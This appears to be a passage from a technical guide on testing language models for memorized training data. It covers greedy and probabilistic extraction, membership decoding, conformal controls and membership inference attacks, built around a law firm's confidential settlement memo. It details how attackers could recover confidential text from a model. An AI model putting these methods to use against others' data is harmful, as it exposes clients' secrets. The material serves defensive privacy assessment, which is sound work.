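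*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats the result as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, since most attackers don't have the document. Attacks that begin without any training text give a loose lower bound. The upper bound is only approximate because another prompt may bring out a passage that the document's true opening doesn't. Even without the document, an outsider can often guess how a settlement memo begins.

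### The standard test

The common version has four steps:

1. Choose the documents. A random sample gives an average rate for the training data as a whole. For confidentiality, the assessor should add the files that look most exposed.
2. Cut a passage of 100 tokens from each document and split it in two. The first 50 tokens are the prefix and the next 50 are the suffix. Fifty tokens are roughly 35 to 40 English words.
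3. Prompt the model with the prefix alone and let it write 50 tokens.
4. Compare the output with the suffix. The share of passages that match is the extraction rate.

The fifty-token suffix is only a convention, and it suits novels better than secrets. Suppose the Halden figure sits in the middle of a suffix, and the model gives the figure's three tokens a joint probability of 0.48, as before. If each of the other 47 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the model reproduces the whole suffix exactly about once in 75,000 attempts. A tester using the common cut-off of one in a thousand would record this passage as not extracted, although anyone who types the words leading up to the figure would get it nearly half the time. The assessor should end the prefix just before the secret and use the secret itself as the suffix.

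A model can more easily guess a short suffix without having memorized it. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on ten-token suffixes from Wikipedia. It reproduced unseen suffixes about a quarter as often as suffixes from its training data, so a short-suffix test needs matched controls.

The same paper breaks an extraction test into five parts: the model, the method for picking tokens, the prompts, the score, and the rule that turns a score into a finding. A test report should state all five, because changing any of them can change the extraction rate severalfold.

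### One attempt or many

The simplest test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each passage gets a yes or a no. Most early studies used this method because it needs only one attempt per passage.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example of memorization that a greedy-decoding test misses. They prompted Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, with a 50-token prefix from that data. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly. The true token at the following position ranked second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and never returned to the original text. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2 percent chance of writing the entire suffix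 correctly. The greedy test would classify this passage as safe, but a user who repeated the prompt with this sampling method would get it about once in six tries.

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes or no with that percentage, which is the suffix's generation probability. The tester gets it from a single reading of the prefix and the true suffix. If it is q, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a probability p of at least one success, an attacker therefore needs

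n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

attempts. For the Pythia passage, with q = 0.162, a 95 percent chance of success takes 17 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues ran both tests on 10,000 emails from the Enron archive, which is in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of them from the model with 2.8 billion weights and 3.07 percent from the one with 12 billion. With enough attempts, sampling could extract 9.04 percent from the smaller model and 16.07 percent from the larger. These sampling figures are upper limits for one prompt and one way of sampling, and some of the emails would take a huge number of attempts to extract.

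The greedy rate can also overstate what a user is likely to see. On the 2.8-billion-weight model, the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of being reproduced rose to the greedy rate only at about 17 attempts per email. Greedy and repeated-attempt tests can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, but GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of attempts.

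An assessor should therefore report how many attempts it would take to extract each secret, and compare that with how many an attacker could make. Hayes and colleagues decline to set a general threshold, since a stock phrase and a phone number need different ones. They suggest that a provider could limit queries to fewer than an attacker would need. That works only if attackers can't get the weights.

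### Small differences in wording

An exact-match test doesn't count a passage as reproduced if even one space differs. In one case the original had "money—that" and the model wrote the same words with a space after the dash. Near-verbatim tests allow a fixed number of edits, usually up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens out of 50.

Greedy decoding produces only one output, so allowing for edits is easy. Working out the probability that the model writes any acceptable near-copy is much harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Estimating the probability by sampling can take many attempts. If the model has a 1 percent chance of writing a near-copy, the tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Reliably estimating a 0.1 percent chance takes about 100,000 attempts.

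*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes less computation. At each step, the program extends 20 partial continuations with their most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the model will produce a near-copy, because it leaves out any near-copies the search dropped.

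They tried the four combinations on OLMo 2 32B with 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. In the probabilistic tests, a passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it.

| Match required | Greedy | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five edits in 50 tokens | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The strictest and most common test found less than a quarter as many matches as the most lenient one. On passages written after the model's training data ended, match rates on all four tests were close to zero, so the extra matches were probably not lucky guesses.

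The gap between exact and near-copy matching can be much larger for a single passage. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages fell below the threshold on exact matching but passed it once edits were allowed. The exact wording of 1,289 of them could not appear, because at least one token was not among the 40 the model could choose from at that point. One of the 1,606 had an 86 percent chance of being generated as a near-copy.

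Near-verbatim matching can produce false matches when the secret is short. If the model writes the Halden sentence with "300,000" in place of "418,250", only two tokens differ, so the test would count a match even though the model got the one confidential fact wrong. An assessor could require the secret's tokens to match exactly and allow edits everywhere else. Neither test would catch a paraphrase of the figure.

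### Passages the model half remembers

Greedy decoding narrowly fails to reproduce some training passages. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) counts how many of a training passage's last ten tokens differ from the model's top prediction, given the correct text up to that point. The test covered 7,000 passages of web text, scientific papers, code and other material in Pythia's training data. For Pythia 6.9B, 10.5 percent of the passages had no mismatches, 8.2 percent had one and 10.6 percent had two.

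Chen and Shokri describe every passage with at least one wrong token, 89.5 percent of the total, as partially memorized. This label is too broad, because any competent model predicts some tokens correctly in a text it has never seen. Five correct tokens out of ten may show only that the text was predictable. Passages with one or two wrong tokens are more worrying, because a small correction would lead the model to reproduce the rest.

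Their method for making that correction is called membership decoding. It compares the model under test with a reference model, a much smaller one that probably memorized less. At each step the method looks at the 20 tokens that the tested model considers most probable and gives each a score:

score = 2 × (probability in the tested model) / (1.5 × probability in the reference model + 0.5)

The token with the highest score becomes the next one, and the process repeats. Suppose that after "the Halden settlement was" the tested model gives "400" a probability of 0.30 and "418" a probability of 0.25. Greedy decoding would choose "400". The reference model gives "400" a probability of 0.20, since settlements are often round figures, and "418" only 0.001. The scores are 0.75 for "400" and about 1.0 for "418", so membership decoding picks the true token. It favours tokens to which the tested model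 gives a much higher probability than the reference model does, which is roughly what memorization looks like.

In practice, membership decoding works only some of the time. On the five Pythia models, it recovered on average between 5 and 9 percent of the suffixes where greedy decoding got one token wrong, and under 1 percent of those where it got two wrong. It also failed on about one in eight of the suffixes that greedy decoding got right. On Pythia 6.9B, it lost about as many suffixes as it gained, so an assessor should run both tests and count a passage as reproduced if either succeeds.

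The results still matter for confidentiality because the attacker needs little. A reference model with 70 million weights helped attack a model with 12 billion. Longer suffixes gave little extra protection. On Pythia 2.8B the method recovered 6.6 percent of ten-token suffixes with one wrong token, and 6.0 percent of fifty-token ones.

### What access the tester needs

The choice of test depends largely on the assessor's access to the model. An assessor hired by the developer can usually work with the weights. An outsider may have only a chat window or a programming interface (API), which sometimes returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

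| Test | Access needed | Work per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, exact or near-verbatim | Weights, or an API that allows the tester to switch off random sampling | One generation |
| Probabilistic, exact | Weights, or an API that returns the probability of every token in a text the tester supplies | One reading of the passage |
| Probabilistic, near-verbatim | In practice, weights | About 20 generations |
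| Membership decoding | Probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each step, and a reference model that divides text into the same tokens | One generation on each of two models |
| Repeated sampling | A chat window | About 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing something with a probability of one in a thousand |

The standard test suits a model that simply continues whatever text it gets. A chatbot instead replies to its user, so it may comment on the prefix or decline to continue it even if its weights hold the suffix. Failure to reproduce a document in a chat window is therefore weaker evidence against memorization than the same failure in the underlying model.

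A provider can make some tests harder for attackers by limiting what its API returns. Chen and Shokri found that when the model's top token was wrong, the true token was among the top 20 roughly 80 percent of the time. That share fell steadily as they reduced the number of tokens shown. Returning only the top token would defeat membership decoding, but repeated sampling would still work.

Diffusion language models, a newer type, also need a different test. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. The order varies from run to run, so one pass through the model doesn't give the probability of a passage. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, average over repeated runs instead. They found that diffusion models leaked less personal information than comparable ordinary models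 when both had to complete the same prefixes, and that using more rounds generally made exact reproduction more likely. A test with a few rounds could therefore understate the leakage from a product that uses many.

### Size, repetition and context

Carlini and others introduced the prefix test in 2021. According to Xiong and colleagues, Carlini's team recovered hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2 and observed that larger models memorized more. Many later studies also found this size effect. In the Enron experiment, the greedy rate rose from 0.76 percent for the Pythia model with one billion weights to 3.07 percent for the one with twelve billion.

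Repetition in the training data also strongly affects memorization. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which a model generated ten times as much memorized text when its developers left exact and near duplicates in the data as when they removed them. Another study found that memorization rises faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize text with few duplicates. This matters to a law firm because the Halden figure probably appears in several drafts of the memo, in the emails that circulated them and in the settlement agreement. Removing identical files would leave most of those copies in place.

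A 2023 study by Carlini and others showed that models reproduce more memorized text when given longer prompts. Xiong and colleagues report that the probability of exact reproduction rose by orders of magnitude as the prompt grew from 50 to 950 tokens. An insider or opposing party who has most of a document is therefore a greater risk than a stranger who has only its first line, and the assessor should test prefixes of several lengths.

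The longest prefix doesn't always work best, however. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, tested 100,000 passages from Pythia's training data and found some that they could extract only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier version of the same model. They then counted a passage as extracted if any of several attacks succeeded. Trying small changes to the prompt extracted over 20 percent more text than using a single prompt, and using several versions of the model raised the extraction rate by up to half. Combining the attacks roughly doubled the rate. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the totals, but the combined attacks still extracted more than any one attack.

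These results count against relying on any single test, even a good one. A provider that keeps old versions of a model online should test them together, because an attacker can use them together. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compares a suffix's probability after the prefix alone with its probability when other text surrounds the prefix. The surrounding text makes the test closer to real use, where a sentence usually appears in the middle of a longer conversation.

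### Two hundred books

An average rate can hide a document that the model has memorized almost completely. The clearest evidence comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. Half of the books were chosen at random, and the other half included works by authors who were suing Meta and a mix of popular and obscure titles.

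Their test starts a new 100-token passage every ten characters of a book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*, and computes the probability that the model will produce each passage's suffix. They could then report what share of a book's text lies in a suffix that the model can reproduce with at least a given probability.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It reproduced only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3 with a probability of at least 0.1 percent, but 91 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel lay in suffixes it would generate with a probability of at least 1 percent, and 43 percent in suffixes with a probability of at least one half. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs, the share at the 1 percent threshold was 0.38 percent. Given only the first few words of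 *Harry Potter*, the model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book using beam search.

Memorization depended on training choices as well as model size. At the one-in-a-thousand threshold, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, could reproduce about 4 and 6 percent. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of the same size.

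Longer prefixes let Llama 3.1 70B reproduce much more of some books. It could reproduce about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. It could reproduce little of other books at any prefix length. An assessor who had stopped at 50 tokens would have wrongly grouped *Beloved* with those books.

A law firm can't use these percentages to predict how much of its own files a model will memorize, because confidential memos aren't quoted thousands of times online as bestsellers are. Memorization is probably uneven in the firm's files too, so the assessor should run the sliding test through all of every sensitive file if the budget allows. Cooper and colleagues needed 394 days of processor time for about 3,000 experiments, but a firm testing one model on a few hundred short memos would need far less.

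### Deployed products and developers' own figures

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open models lack, but the safeguards don't remove memorized text from the weights, as Nasr and others showed in their 2023 attack on chatbots. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting book text from several newer products as well, though not every attempt succeeded.

Ordinary users aren't trying to extract training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares how often a model reproduces training text under ordinary prompts with how often it does so when the prompt is a prefix from the training data. Its score divides the ordinary rate by the sum of the two rates, so a score of one half would mean the rates are equal. A firm that wants to give its clients a fair description of the risk should measure both rates, since the prefix test alone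 can't show how often an associate will accidentally see another client's figure.

Some developers publish extraction rates when they release a model. Google's reports on its open-weight Gemma models define the memorization rate as the share of a model's outputs in a prefix test that match its training data. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma 3 models memorized long passages at a much lower rate than earlier models. The rates for the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights differed only slightly, so size mattered less than for Pythia. Approximate matches were on average about 24 times as common as exact ones.

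Google also ran an automated scanner for personal information on the memorized outputs and detected none. This is useful evidence about phone numbers and addresses but weaker evidence about confidential business facts, because such a scanner would probably miss a settlement figure on its own.

To test *VaultGemma* (2025), which Google trained with differential privacy, testers split about a million passages from across the training data into 50-token prefixes and suffixes. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation" and remove certain personal information, but describing the filtering does not measure what the finished model will reproduce.

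Published memorization rates can help a firm choose between models if the developers used the same prefix length, way of picking tokens and definition of a match. They can't support a promise to a particular client, because they are averages over the developer's training data and don't cover any files the firm adds later by fine-tuning.

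## Telling memorization apart from good guessing

Published extraction rates measure how often a model completes its own training text. A capable model also completes some text it has never seen, because much writing is predictable, so a match alone does not show memorization. Before telling a firm that its model has memorized a memo, an assessor has to rule out that the model guessed the text or that the prompt revealed it.

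### When the prompt supplies the answer

A model can output training data without having memorized it, most plainly when the prompt asks it to repeat the text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat them exactly. It succeeded with 70.1 percent of them. On 3,000 entries written after its training data ended, it succeeded with 70.6 percent. The second figure shows that the model was copying its prompt, although the first alone would look like an enormous leak.

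A memorization test can give a false positive when the prompt contains part of the text. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model write it. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly relaxed version of this search on Llama 2 13B. It found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky that is widely quoted online. It also found a prompt for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke in 2026, years after the model was trained, and that prompt contained several of Brunson's words.

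Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, finds the same problem in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on commercial models. That study fine-tuned each model on one author's novels and then tested it on a held-out book. It gave the model a summary of each excerpt, asked it 100 times to write the passage in full, and counted every run of five or more words that matched text anywhere in the book. On this measure, models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book.

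Cooper objects that a run like "two cups on the table" is ordinary English, and that the summaries supply names, events and their order. Five words is also far short of the 50 tokens researchers normally require. In 24 of the paper's 243 results, a model counted as having memorized 20 to 51 percent of a book under this measure, although no single answer matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. Running the same procedure on novels published after the models' training would show how much of the 85 to 90 percent is guesswork, but the paper does not include that test.

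### Scoring a text against matched controls

Some earlier studies made this comparison informally. Hayes and colleagues checked their Enron results against 10,000 emails from another collection. Pythia 2.8B could generate fewer than 1 percent of these, compared with more than 5 percent of the Enron emails under the same conditions. The gap suggests that the model memorized some of the Enron emails, but the other collection was built for spam research, so its emails may be easier or harder to predict than office correspondence. The comparison also gives no rule for deciding whether the model memorized a particular email.

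Cooper and colleagues supply such a rule. It relies on matched controls, which resemble the text under test in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable it is, except that the model never trained on them. For the Halden memo, these could be other settlement memos from the same firm. The assessor then does the following:

1. Fix the model, the prompts and the scoring method, and choose an acceptable false-positive rate, before seeing any scores.
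2. Score each of the N controls, for example by the generation probability of its suffix.
3. Score the memo in exactly the same way.
4. Claim memorization only if the memo's score beats a cutoff taken from the controls' scores.

This is a conformal test, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how the scores are spread. It gives the memo a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the memo) / (N + 1)

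Suppose the assessor has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If three controls score at least as high as the memo, p is 4/1,000, or 0.4 percent, and the assessor can claim memorization. If twelve do, p is 1.3 percent and the assessor makes no claim. A claim is allowed with at most nine such controls, so the memo must score strictly higher than the tenth-highest control.

The test works because, if the model never trained on the memo and the memo is otherwise like the controls, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It would then reach the top ten by luck 1 percent of the time.

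The same reasoning limits how strong a claim N controls can support. A memo the model hasn't memorized would still outscore all 999 controls by luck once in a thousand times, so p can never fall below 1/(N + 1), or 0.1 percent here. An assessor who demands a stricter rate with that many controls can never claim memorization. A false-positive rate of one in a million takes 999,999 controls.

The 1 percent false alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the assessor might have drawn. In an example with 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1 percent, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true rate would exceed the target for 44 percent of possible sets but would be at most 0.18 percent for 95 percent of them. The rate also applies to each text separately, so a firm that tests 300 memos at 1 percent should expect about three false alarms even if the model memorized none of them.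 Keeping the chance of even one false alarm among 5,000 texts to 0.1 percent would take about five million controls.

### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which are in the model's training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The test used a 50-token prefix from each passage and greedy decoding.

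| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-positive floor set by the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With ten-token suffixes, the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls, which gives a floor of 92/5,001. The test would therefore find about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate even in text the model never saw. With fifty-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff date. A fifty-token match alone is therefore strong evidence of memorization.

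Generation probabilities allow a finer test, because the assessor can choose a cutoff for any false-positive rate down to the limit. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the cutoff is a probability of 0.95 for ten-token suffixes and about nine in a million for fifty-token suffixes. The cutoff for short suffixes is so high because the model also assigns probabilities close to 1 to some short suffixes it has not seen. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the test finds memorization in 1.06 percent of passages with the short suffix and 2.64 percent with the long one. The model reproduces long suffixes much less often, but they provide more evidence of memorization.

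The controls also have to be free of older text, which is hard to ensure because an entry from 2024 can quote an earlier one. A close check found 12 such controls out of 5,000. Removing them raised the share of passages that the test could show to be memorized from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at its strictest setting. Cooper and colleagues call the uncleaned result conservative, which is true for someone trying to prove memorization, but a firm using it to look for leaks would have missed most of the passages that the cleaned test detected. If the controls are less predictable than the texts under test, the cutoff is too low and the test raises too many false alarms.

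### Taking a census of one book

The conformal test suits samples from a large population, but an assessor may need to know how much of one particular document a model has memorized. For this, Cooper and colleagues take a census, as they did with *The Da Vinci Code*. They run the sliding test from their earlier book study over the whole text, and over a control book by the same author that is too recent for the model to have seen. The cutoff is the highest score in the control book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

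These controls also need to be cleaned of text the model may have seen in training. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has certainly seen. A single well-known quotation could push the cutoff close to 1, so the researchers removed passages they could trace to older sources. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B with fifty-token suffixes.

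| Book | Cutoff | Share memorized | Share scoring at least 100,000 times the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

Although tiny, a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is ten times the highest probability the model gives any fifty-token passage in the later Dan Brown novel. The last column shows that most of the memorized text scores far above the cutoff. A census of overlapping passages has no false-positive rate, because the passages share most of their words and so aren't independent samples. The cutoff is the highest score in one comparable book, and a different control book would probably give a somewhat different cutoff.

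### Memorized but out of reach

Most of these memorized passages would never appear in an ordinary user's answers. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of extractable memorization, under which a text has to meet both of these conditions:

- its score beats the cutoff from a matched comparison
- a fixed procedure generates it within a stated number of queries, with a stated probability, whether by repeated sampling or by a method of similar cost

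With 100,000 queries and a probability of 95 percent, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies word for word, and 18.7 percent qualifies if up to five tokens in fifty may differ. To qualify by sampling, a passage needs a probability of about three in 100,000 per attempt, which is more than a quadrillion times the cutoff. The model gives these passages vastly more probability than similar prose by the same author, which answers the argument that it reproduces training text by luck, like a monkey typing Shakespeare at random.

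The definition is useful, but its result depends on the chosen budget and method. Cooper and colleagues also ran a beam search for each of the book's passages, using about as much compute as 20 samples. Exact matches among the 800 continuations it returned for each passage covered 10.4 percent of the book, including 1.8 percent that random sampling would not reach within 100,000 attempts. An outsider would still have to recognise the right continuation among the 800, and would get 6.1 percent of the book by taking only the top result.

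An assessor working for a law firm should report both the extractable share, which measures the current risk from a particular attack, and the memorized share, which measures how much text in the weights a better attack could find.

### Whether extraction is evidence at all

Some researchers doubt that extraction shows memorization. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it could complete from the first. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and found that the retrained model still completed over 60 percent of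 the sequences.

Liu and colleagues then deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, which removed almost a third of the training data. The model still produced about 1 percent of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They also searched the original training data for a few of the sequences that the model had still produced after they deleted only exact copies, and found near-copies of each one.

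They also produced the effect deliberately. They chose texts of about 1,000 characters, including an excerpt from a recent news article, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one set-up, they replaced about half the tokens in every version with random ones, and even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to reproduce the original exactly. If a law firm redacts different words in each of several drafts, a model trained on all of them may be able to reconstruct the full sentence.

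Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model may produce a text because it has learned a general skill. For example, a model that can add will give the right sum without having seen it before. They trained small models on increasing amounts of carefully deduplicated text. Models trained on little data reproduced all of their training sequences from long prefixes, but with enough data the rate fell to almost exactly the rate for unseen text. They conclude that every successful extraction at that point came from generalization.

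Cooper and colleagues reply that both papers treat near-copies of training text as unseen, so some of their apparent counterexamples are really memorization. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure does not undermine a calibrated claim made with another. This answers Liu and colleagues well, since their own searches found the near-copies. It is a less complete answer to Morris and colleagues, who removed duplicates but not near-duplicates. Their result is still consistent with the matched comparison, because when a model reproduces training text no more often than unseen text, the test correctly yields no claim of memorization.

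Averages like these give an individual client little assurance. Morris and colleagues measure memorization in bits, by how much more probable the trained model makes a text than a reference model does. From experiments with random data, they estimate that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. The increase in the Halden figure's probability from one in a million to 0.48 is about 19 bits, or the capacity of roughly five weights. If the estimate holds for larger models, one with eight billion weights could store more than a billion secrets of that size. It can't memorize most of its training data, but the average doesn't rule out that it memorized this memo.

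### False alarms and missed leaks

The conformal test limits false alarms but not missed leaks. This suits researchers, and anyone who has to prove memorization in a dispute, because they regard a false claim as worse than a missed one. For a firm that promises confidentiality, a missed leak is worse because it can expose a client, while a false alarm leads to an investigation.

The Wikipedia experiment shows roughly how many cases a strict test can miss. With cleaned controls and sampling from all possible tokens, the test found that OLMo 2 32B had memorized 3.7 percent of the training passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. At a rate of 10 percent, it found 23.2 percent after subtracting the false positives. The strict test therefore missed at least five in six of the passages that left a measurable trace, although most of them would be very hard to extract. Both settings may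 also miss memorized passages that the prompt doesn't bring out. Cooper and colleagues stress that a result below the cutoff doesn't show that a text wasn't memorized. An assessor looking for leaks should accept many more false alarms than a researcher would, and examine each flagged passage more closely.

Even then, a confidentiality claim needs a limit on the leaks that remain. To set that limit, the assessor would have to know what share of memorized texts the test catches. Measuring that share requires a set of texts already known to be memorized, which nobody has for a firm's real files.

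Short secrets like the Halden figure are the hardest to calibrate. At three tokens, the certified false-positive rate for exact Wikipedia matches was about 22 percent. An assessor who used the ten-token cutoff of 0.95 would make no claim about the memo, even though the model gives the true figure in nearly half of attempts.

Other six-digit figures in the same sentence would make better controls, but picking them at random would set the cutoff too low, because real settlements are often round numbers, which a model can easily predict. Figures from real memos avoid this problem, but a firm might have only 50 suitable ones, so it could not certify a false-positive rate below about 2 percent. The test could still miss a memorized figure that comes out once in a thousand attempts, since a model that has never seen the memo may well give a round sum like 300,000 a higher probability than that.

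## Testing whether a document was in the training data

If extraction tests can't settle whether a model memorized the Halden memo, the assessor can still ask the simpler question of whether the memo was in the training data. Membership inference is an attempt to answer this without having the model write anything. The assessor gives the model the complete memo and measures how well the model predicts it.

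For some organisations, whether a document was in the training data is itself confidential. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the training data learns his diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which first applied this kind of test to machine learning, used hospital discharge records as one of its test sets for this reason.

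### From a loss score to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test uses the model's loss on the text. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and one with 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the tester flags any text whose loss is below a cutoff.

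A document's loss depends on how predictable its text is, as well as on whether the model trained on it. A standard confidentiality clause has a low loss in almost any model, while a memo full of unusual names may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the loss test on an image classifier. It was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But it was right only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates as most likely to be training data.

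Their own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, judges each text by its own standard:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of the same kind of data, arranged so that half of them train on the text and half do not.
2. Measure each reference model's score on the text. For language models this can simply be the loss.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the text and another to the scores of those that did not.
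4. Measure the score of the model under test, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
5. Flag the text if the ratio exceeds a cutoff, chosen to keep the false-positive rate acceptably low.

Suppose that reference models trained on the Halden memo have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and those trained without it average 2.3. In both groups the losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.05 from the firm's model would then be about 20 times as likely if the model had trained on the memo as if it had not. The same loss on a different memo might not be evidence of training, because models that never trained on that memo might predict it just as well.

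The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that no other test on the same score catches more members at a given false-positive rate, provided that the curves are right. But the test takes a lot of compute. Carlini and others trained 256 reference models for most of their datasets. A version that needs less compute uses only models trained without the text and estimates how often they would predict it as well as the tested model does. In the Halden example, they would do so about 0.6 percent of the time.

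### Why an average hides the worst cases

A more lenient cutoff correctly flags more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cutoff. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

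Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show how average accuracy can mislead. The first identifies a known 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05 percent of the time about anybody. Both have the same overall accuracy, but against a clinic with 10,000 patients, the first would reveal ten diagnoses and the second practically nothing.

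AUC has a similar problem, because most of the area comes from false-positive rates that no attacker would accept. Carlini and others therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. Attacks can rank differently on this measure than on accuracy. On their image classifier, the loss test was 59.4 percent accurate but identified no members at that false-positive rate. An older attack that concentrates on unusual images was only 53.5 percent accurate but identified 2.2 percent of members, and LiRA identified 8.4 percent. On a small language model, LiRA identified 1.4 percent.

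### Attacks on language models

Few researchers had the resources to run LiRA on language models of any size before Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and the training data contained over 20 billion tokens of web text. Each attack used 128 reference models.

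When the models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the largest model had an AUC of only 0.553. Larger models leaked more when the amount of training text stayed the same. Repetition raised the AUC of a model with 44 million weights from 0.620 after one pass through its data to 0.744 after two passes through half as much. This is a concern for firms that fine-tune, since they often train on a small set of files several times.

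Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts that LiRA exposes are the ones a user could extract. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly in a model with 140 million weights, of which 713 were in the training data. Then they computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens of each text with the next 50. Even the easiest training text to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, and they found no correlation between how strongly LiRA flagged a text and how easily it could be extracted. These models are tiny by current standards, so the link may be closer in a model that memorizes whole novels. Still, an assessor should not treat a failed extraction attempt as evidence that membership is hidden, or a successful membership test as evidence that the contents can be extracted.

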